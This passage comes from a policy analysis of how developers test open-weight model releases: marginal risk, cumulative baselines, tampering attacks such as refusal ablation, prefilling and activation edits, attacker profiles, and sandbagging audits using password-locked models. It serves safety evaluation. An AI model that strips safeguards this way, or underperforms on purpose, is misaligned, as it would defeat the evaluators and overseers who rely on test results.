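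Fine-tuning the rivals by the same amount would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead, so the missing tests strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. They would have been a serious problem if gpt-oss had come out far ahead, because OpenAI could not have told whether the model was more dangerous or had just received more training. The original gpt-oss also clearly beat the rivals on the troubleshooting test, so the malicious fine-tuning can't fully explain the lead there.

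OpenAI's comparison with its closed model o3 has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues used a non-refusing version of o3, which ordinary customers could not access, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards stopped some attackers, the scores understate how much gpt-oss added to what those attackers could do. This matters less for the finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability threshold, because that finding used o3 as a reference for capability.

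Thinking Machines compared Inkling's helpful-only versions with existing open-weight models, but it did not name those models in its post or say whether it had removed their refusals. The comparison was like for like if it had, and cautious if it left the models as released. Either would be better than comparing refusal rates.

The company calls the finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Test scores do not measure this ease of use. A model that scores slightly lower than its rivals but runs on a laptop could give many more people the same ability.

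Marginal risk also depends on price. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, almost 45 times as much. Judged by score alone, V4-Pro added nothing to what attackers could already do with Opus 4.5, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make far more attempts with V4-Pro.

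### When small steps add up

Every release that passes a marginal-risk test becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the strongest open model scores 50 after tampering, and five developers in turn release models that each add 4 points, the baseline rises to 70.

| Release | Score after tampering | Added to the previous best | Added to the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
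| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

If each developer may add up to 5 points, all five can publish, and together they add 20. Tse and colleagues, citing *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can compound into a large one even when every release looks acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold, but they don't specify how often to do this or what should trigger a change.

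A fixed baseline would make the accumulation visible. A rule allowing no more than 10 points above the original 50 would stop the third release. But someone would have to choose the starting date, and an old baseline would eventually count against every new model, including those that added nothing beyond their immediate predecessors. It would also overstate the effect of withholding the fifth model, which would prevent an increase of 4 points, not 20, because four models are already public.

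That defence of the moving baseline works only if the other developers would act the same way regardless. Each release raises the baseline that the next developer can use to justify its own, so withholding the fifth model might also delay the sixth. A company that published several of the five would also have a weak claim to be responsible only for the risk added by the latest one.

An absolute threshold avoids having to choose a comparison date. With a limit of 65, the fourth release would be the first to fail, whatever other companies had done. OpenAI's High level works this way, because it does not rise automatically with each rival release. The red lines in the Concordia and Z.ai framework serve the same purpose, although Tse and colleagues also want thresholds to reflect society's ability to withstand attacks. Under their approach, a model too dangerous to publish this year could become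 acceptable after defenders patch the relevant systems.

Under an absolute threshold, a developer may have to withhold a model even when attackers already have access to equivalent ones. Withholding it deprives its intended users of the benefits but hinders attackers very little. NTIA gave a related reason for considering marginal risk, which was to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Using both tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is probably most sensible, because it limits the total risk while also showing how much a particular release adds to it.

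Supporters of open models can also point out that benefits accumulate, so five releases that each help cyber defenders a little could together help them a lot. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can run open models on their own infrastructure, adapt them and depend less on a few closed providers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (The Batch, July 2026) that an accidental attack on Hugging Face had shown how open models make cyber defence easier.

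Developers have to measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If a new model adds little risk because people can already download something equivalent, it also adds little benefit, unless it is cheaper, easier to adapt or better in a neglected language. A developer who compares the marginal risk with the total benefit will nearly always conclude that publishing is justified.

### How far open models trail closed ones

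In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models in hacking. Leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on 70 short tasks. In a long attack on a simulated network, it got as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

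In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark sees the longer gap on the network attack as a sign that open models can look strong on individual tasks but generalise less well. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. An earlier edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put the gap in general capability at four to eight months.

These figures don't support the stronger claims on either side. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote in June that open models had closed the gap with the frontier. If that were true, releasing another open model would add little to what closed models could already do, but a lag of several months is a long time in this field. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI said its estimate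 could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

The gap in capability between two models also differs from the gap in what an attacker can get from them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best closed model would score 90 without safeguards, but its safeguards and account checks limit an attacker to 15. An open model that scores 60 after tampering is 30 points less capable than the closed model, but it gives that attacker 45 points more. AISI makes a similar distinction when it describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

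Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, once described a lag of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models as a good balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*). AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking is now mostly below that range. By autumn, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, less than six months after Anthropic announced the latter.

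Lambert then went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had come out with open weights in April. On this view, the release would have sped up a change that was already coming and caused more security incidents, but not a sudden jump in risk. After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October, Lambert returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October. Lambert largely stood by it, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period of adjustment.

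Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which Lambert takes as a reminder that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm.

October's events don't show how much risk open weights added. Closed models can also find software flaws, and many of the people searching for flaws were trying to fix them. To measure the marginal risk of GLM-5.3, researchers would need to know which attacks used it and whether the attackers could have carried them out with other tools. Lambert's point about acceleration is still useful because it adds time to the comparison. A release that makes a dangerous ability available six months earlier has a marginal risk even if others would have released the same ability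 later, and that risk depends on what defenders could have done in those six months.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained one of them in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). He expects that a major attack, meaning one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

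This is a prediction about which model an attacker would use, and marginal risk depends on what the attacker would have done without it. Releasing that model might have made no difference if three similar open models were available, but it might have made the attack possible if no other model was good enough. Casper and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper on open-weight risk management that it was unclear how much risk open models would add compared with closed ones. The prediction is consistent with that uncertainty.

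### Whether tampering is already in the baseline

Thousands of modified models are already in circulation, so a developer can argue that easy tampering is nothing new. This is mostly correct when the comparison is with other open models, since attackers can remove the refusals of nearly all of them and one more such model gives them no new method. The argument is wrong when the comparison is with closed models, which outsiders normally can't edit. Easy tampering therefore counts as an added risk of open weights under NTIA's first condition, but largely not under its third.

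Tampering may still expose abilities that existing models lack. In the invented example, the new model scored 60 after tampering and the existing one 58, so attackers gained 2 points. If the new model had scored 85 after tampering, they would have gained 27, even with the same method of removing safeguards and the same score of 20 as released. The baseline includes the technique and the abilities of existing models, but not the additional abilities of a more capable model.

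This also affects how much a lasting safeguard is worth. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat and that its willingness to cooperate is the critical variable within that limit. It also questions whether developers should release a dangerous model without robust guardrails. A safeguard that survives tampering may prevent little harm if the open model only matches its rivals, because an attacker can switch to an unprotected one. It could prevent more if the model is clearly ahead, because attackers have no equal substitute. If the safeguard held that model's score at 50 after tampering instead of 85, attackers would be no better off than with the existing model at 58, as long as no other developer published an equally capable model without protection.

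## Where the assumptions conflict

Developers, outside testers and regulators can all say they have considered the worst case while assuming very different attackers. In the table, safeguards are "on" if the attacker has to get past them and "off" if testers remove the refusals first. "Not named" means a text neither requires the attack nor rules it out.

| Framework or test | Prompt | Prefilling | Activations | Weights | Attacker's budget | Safeguards |
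|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, capability | Not named | Not named | Not named | Fine-tuning, if the weights will be public | High end of what it expects | Off |
| The same framework, safeguards | Jailbreaks | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not stated | On |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Jailbreaks | Not named | Not named | Removal of safeguards, no method named | Low to medium, for weapons | Both |
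| EU Code of Practice, safeguards | Jailbreaks | Not named | Not named | Fine-tuning | Not stated | On |
| Tse and colleagues | Published jailbreaks | Not named | Yes | Fine-tuning, editing and others | Four levels, up to a developer's own | Both |
| Kapoor and colleagues, marginal risk | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Assessors must state it | Not stated |
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | No | No | No | Fine-tuning | Seven figures in dollars | Off |
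| The same study, rival open models | Jailbreaks, on one test | No | No | No | Not stated | On |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Direct requests | Not reported | Not reported | Fine-tuning | Not stated | Off for capability |
| Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Direct requests | Yes | No | No | Very small | On |
| Che and colleagues | Five attacks | No | Two attacks | Four attacks | Up to 16 fine-tuning steps | On |
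| Hossain and colleagues | No | No | One attack, at the first layer | Eight attacks | 40 trials per fine-tuning attack | On |
| Kuo and colleagues | No | One fixed opening | Fixed removal, stored in the weights | Fine-tuning, in one experiment | Up to 96 versions of an edit | On |
| *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* | Malicious instructions | Yes | Refusal ablation | No | Low | On |

Among the frameworks and official rules, only the one from Concordia AI and Z.ai (Tse and colleagues) names activation changes as an attack.

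### Mismatched attackers

OpenAI's framework has two rows because its capability tests assume an attacker who can retrain the model, while its safeguard tests mostly assume one who can only type prompts. This mismatch would matter if an open-weight model reached the High capability threshold, because its release would then depend on how well its safeguards held up against an attacker who can retrain it.

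The TAR and SEAM papers claim resistance only to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues object that most large models already contain much harmful knowledge, so attackers often fine-tune only to remove refusals, which refusal ablation also does.

Marginal-risk assessments can also assume different attackers for the models they compare. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival models, which happened to make its conclusion more cautious. A developer that retrained only the rival models would make its own model look safer than it was.

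The papers also use "inference-time" to mean different things. *Can Open Be Too Open?* uses "inference-time adversary" for anyone who tries to misuse a finished model, including people who only type prompts. Kuo and colleagues call refusal ablation an inference-time attack, although they applied it by changing the weights. A developer could therefore claim to have tested inference-time attacks without editing activations while the model runs.

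Frameworks are vaguest about attackers' skill and money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' published frameworks. The frameworks of Cohere, NAVER and NVIDIA did not describe who might misuse a model for weapons or hacking. Among the passages Zhang quotes from the others, only the one from the coding company Magic gives a sum of money. Magic imagines a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing and the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate. Only the passage from the Emirati company G42 mentions fine-tuning. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions.

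Zhang suggests describing attackers by six attributes, with technical skill separate from knowledge of the subject. That separation would help with activation edits, because making them takes some skill with models but no biology, while checking the resulting answers may take a lot of biology. The attacker's time and money also affect how testers should count successes, and Zhang asks whether the best of 5 attempts or the best of 100 is more realistic. For one set of prompts in Kuo and colleagues' tests of SEAM, a single randomly chosen version of the ablation edit succeeded 4% of the time. When success with any of 96 versions counted, the rate was 73%.

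Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. They warn against considering each level alone, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Conditional activation edits could spread similarly, as a program that people run alongside the original model.

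### Reasons to test activations separately

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its activations, so a test that leaves this out assumes a restriction that does not exist. Hossain and colleagues, for example, give their attacker full access to both weights and internal representations. Such access is a good reason to include activation edits in a threat model, but it doesn't show that they need their own test. The same attacker can edit the weights, and a fixed edit has the same effect whether it is made to the weights or the activations. Only edits that depend on a condition, or that a program searches for again on each request, clearly go beyond what a weight edit can do.

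Activation edits also require little effort. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) found that a single edit, made without training, lowered the refusal rate of a 320-billion-parameter model by 41 to 89 percentage points. Refusals were harder to remove for some categories of request. *Decoy Direction Optimization* argues that public editing tools, rather than fine-tuning, are the easiest way to remove a model's refusals. A developer who tests only fine-tuning may therefore miss the attack that people are most likely to use. However, both papers concern edits stored in the weights, so they support testing for refusal ablation but provide no evidence that a separate run-time test would find more.

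A third reason is that developers can fit a defence to the attacks they expect. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak fine-tuning attack, and the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen3-8B model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a stronger version of the attack, none of the defences they had tuned this way kept the score below 0.82. If developers know that nobody will test edits to activations, they have little reason to defend against them.

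Adding one well-known activation attack would not solve this, because developers would then train against it too. Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART, already trains against a simulated ablation. An attack the developer has not seen would be a better test. An outside tester could keep an activation attack private, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its prompt attack in Che and colleagues' study.

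### Reasons not to

Prefilling often makes an activation test of refusals unnecessary. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with up to 99.4% of harmful requests when testers wrote the opening of its answer, which left almost nothing for an activation edit to add. But Kuo and colleagues' fixed opening achieved little on larger models, and it sometimes made ablation less effective. On a 3-billion-parameter model with the TAR defence, ablation succeeded 22% of the time alone and 13% with the opening added. It therefore makes sense to try prefilling first, then ablation if the model still refuses.

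Critics can also object that a test every model fails is no use for ranking models. In Hossain and colleagues' results, the worst-case harmfulness scores of undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. A buyer looking for the most tamper-resistant model would learn very little from those scores. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know whether the safeguards that decision depends on will hold, so a failure is informative even if every rival fails too. Testers who want a ranking could compare how much effort it takes to break each model.

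Publishing attack methods can help attackers. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* withholds the refusal direction it found and the prompts used to find directions in the more resistant categories, although the general method and the edited model were already public. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their training and did not release the retrained model. Developers can therefore run a test and report the result without publishing instructions, though this makes the result harder for outsiders to check. The risk is greater for new conditional edits because attackers know less about them. Developers therefore have a reason to share the details privately, but the risk is only a weak reason not to run the test.

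The most serious objection to assuming that attackers edit activations is that fine-tuning, or any other way of making a helpful-only model, already gives the worst case. If so, a developer doesn't need to know how an attacker would get past refusals.

### Assuming that every refusal is gone

Under this approach, a developer does not count refusals as a safeguard. It makes a version of the model that does not refuse, measures what that version can do, and publishes the weights only if the result is acceptable.

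There are good reasons for this approach. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to model weights allows the removal of most safeguards. *Can Open Be Too Open?* adds that hardening a model against attack may not make it more secure, because attackers can remove safeguards so cheaply. The approach also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they only stop the model refusing, because a new activation edit of that kind would give the attacker a model that the developer has already tested.

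Testing a model by editing its activations at inference time works best when refusals are all that keep the user from the model's full ability. If something else blocks access to that ability, the test can underestimate the danger.

Unlearning is the clearest example. An unlearned model may answer every question about hazardous biology but get most of them wrong, so removing its refusals changes nothing. The knowledge may still be there, though. Che and colleagues recovered much of it by briefly fine-tuning on harmless biology texts. Tse and colleagues cite research that broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples, or by editing specific directions in the activations. A developer who tested just a helpful-only version could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

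A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to see whether testers could detect this. One team prepared five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to work out which models were underperforming without having the password.

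Training the models not to refuse brought their refusal rates close to zero but recovered none of the hidden ability, and scores on most tests fell. Training on a single correct answer to a task from the same test recovered all of the hidden ability. Training on a different task worked for a model that underperformed on many tests, but not for one that underperformed only on a hacking test. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, had recovered hidden ability by training models not to refuse. Those studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions, which probably explains the difference.

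OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss on biology and hacking would therefore have had a fair chance of bringing out any hidden ability in those subjects. If Inkling had been underperforming on dangerous tasks, Thinking Machines' training for compliance might not have revealed it. There is no evidence that Inkling was underperforming, and Taylor and colleagues had to train their models to do so. But they warn that developers could cause underperformance by accident, through shallow unlearning or through anti-refusal training that removes only open refusals.

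Access to activations can help testers here even if no attacker ever uses it. Taylor and colleagues' testers trained simple classifiers to detect signs of deception in the activations. The classifiers correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged harmless ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a way to look for the parts of a model responsible for underperformance by comparing its attention heads, which move information between tokens, with and without a prefilled opening. Prefilling recovers part of the hidden ability, so the tester needs neither the password nor a correct answer. This could help with open-ended research tasks, where testers may have no correct answer to train on.

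Removing refusals can also damage a model, so that its score understates what an attacker with a less damaging method would get. Developers can guard against this by testing the model's general ability before and after the removal, and by making one helpful-only version through fine-tuning and another through ablation. They should use the higher of the two scores. Comparing the two versions also helps with defences such as Fool's Gold, which makes a model give wrong answers after ablation but may not do so after fine-tuning.

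With these precautions, the helpful-only approach can replace a separate activation test for most models, but not for those whose safety depends on unlearning, because their developers rely on an ability staying hidden.

### Two developers

Suppose a developer will not publish a model that scores *T* or more on a test of dangerous ability. Let *F* be the highest score from all the other tests and *A* the score with an activation edit. The activation test changes the decision only if

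*F* < *T* ≤ *A*

If *F* is at or above *T*, the developer will hold the model back anyway. If *A* is below *T*, the developer can publish with or without the extra test. The next two cases use invented numbers.

Developer A relies on the model not being very capable, and sets the limit at a score of 60. A thoroughly fine-tuned version that refuses nothing scores 40, and an ablated version scores 42. An activation edit would have to add 18 points to the ablated version's score to reach the limit. That is unlikely, because an edit supplies very little new information and there are no refusals left to remove.

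Developer A's position would be weaker if its best score were 56, because an edit that added 5 points would then change the decision. It would also be weaker if light fine-tuning had left many refusals in place, or if there were signs that the model was underperforming. Even then, better training data or tools might add more than an activation edit, so the developer should probably try those first.

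Unlearning reduced the score of Developer B's model from 70 to 26, and the limit for release is 50. The best prompt attack raises the score to 28 and a short fine-tuning run raises it to 38, so the developer plans to publish the model. Then a tester finds an activation edit that raises the score to 55. The edit taught the model nothing new, so at least some of the knowledge must have remained accessible after unlearning, and the developer should withhold the model.

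| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What the release depends on | Low capability | Unlearning that holds |
| Limit (*T*) | 60 | 50 |
| Best score without an activation test (*F*) | 42 | 38 |
| Score with an activation edit (*A*) | 45 | 55 |
| Decision before the test | Publish | Publish |
| Decision after the test | Publish | Hold back |

Developer B's case depends on fine-tuning having missed the problem. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than activation attacks did, so a real developer in B's position who fine-tuned thoroughly would usually find the problem. The activation test is most valuable when unlearning appears to withstand fine-tuning, because the developer might otherwise take that result as proof that the knowledge is gone.

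Developer B should also check that the gain in score reflects recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that an activation attack could improve multiple-choice scores without recovering any biology knowledge. Developer B could ask for written answers, or run the same search on a similar model that was never trained on the hazardous material. If that model's score rises just as much, the edit has probably made both models better at taking the test.

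A negative result would help Developer B less than a positive one. It would show that unlearning withstood the edits the tester tried, but people could keep trying other edits for years after the release. This is less of a problem for Developer A, because there is no known hidden knowledge for a later attack to uncover.

### Testing in order of cost

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for tests at the prompt, activation and weight levels before a model is released. But Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Developers therefore need an order for running the tests and a rule for when to stop.

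The costs below are rough estimates for a small model. They are based on an assumed price of $30 per fine-tuning run, in line with Casper and colleagues' "tens of dollars", and on Hossain and colleagues' finding that their activation search took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning.

| Test | Level | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks and several prefilled openings | Prompt and opening of the answer | A few dollars |
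| Refusal ablation, in about ten versions | Activations or weights | Up to tens of dollars |
| One short fine-tuning run | Weights | $30 |
| One fine-tuning attack with 40 different settings | Weights | $1,200 |
| One activation search | Activations | $210 to $240 |
| An activation search with 40 different settings | Activations | $8,400 to $9,600 |
| Expert training on a dangerous subject | Weights | Up to seven figures |

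Costs would be much higher for a model the size of GLM-5.3. The estimates also leave out staff time, which could easily cost more than the computing if specialists have to check hazardous answers.

Ablation takes so little effort that any developer who relies on refusals, or who needs a helpful-only version, should try it. A developer who relies on refusals can stop testing them once an attack reliably gets past them. If a copied prompt works nearly every time, more demanding attacks will not change the conclusion that the refusals should not count as a safeguard. The developer should then measure capability without them.

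For capability, the developer can hold the model back as soon as any score reaches *T*, unless it has reason to think that the score is misleading. If every score is lower, it can publish once

*F* + *m* < *T*

where *m* is a safety margin for attacks that nobody has tried. With a margin of 10, Developer A gets 42 + 10 = 52, which is below 60, so it can stop without an activation search.

Developer B needs a much larger margin because its model once scored 70, and later attacks might restore that score. Its best score before the activation test was 38, so the margin should start at 70 − 38 = 32. That brings the total to 70, well above the limit of 50, so Developer B has to keep testing. It can justify a smaller margin only if strong attacks of different kinds fail to recover the knowledge. The size of the reduction is a matter of judgement, because there is little evidence on how often a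 new attack succeeds after several others have failed.

Che and colleagues' results give some guidance on choosing attacks. A tester with little money could leave out some attacks that gave similar results, such as pruning and some prompt attacks. Developer B should run an activation search and both kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts, because the two kinds of fine-tuning gave different results. The combinations of attacks that best predicted a model's worst result under prompting usually came from several families. A developer whose model is very different from the small one Che and colleagues studied should be more reluctant to skip tests.

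Some changes call for new tests even after a developer has stopped testing. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after a material change to the model's training data, training method, design, tool use or release method. For example, a company that first offered Developer B's model as a closed service might reasonably have skipped the activation search, but it would need to run one before publishing the weights.
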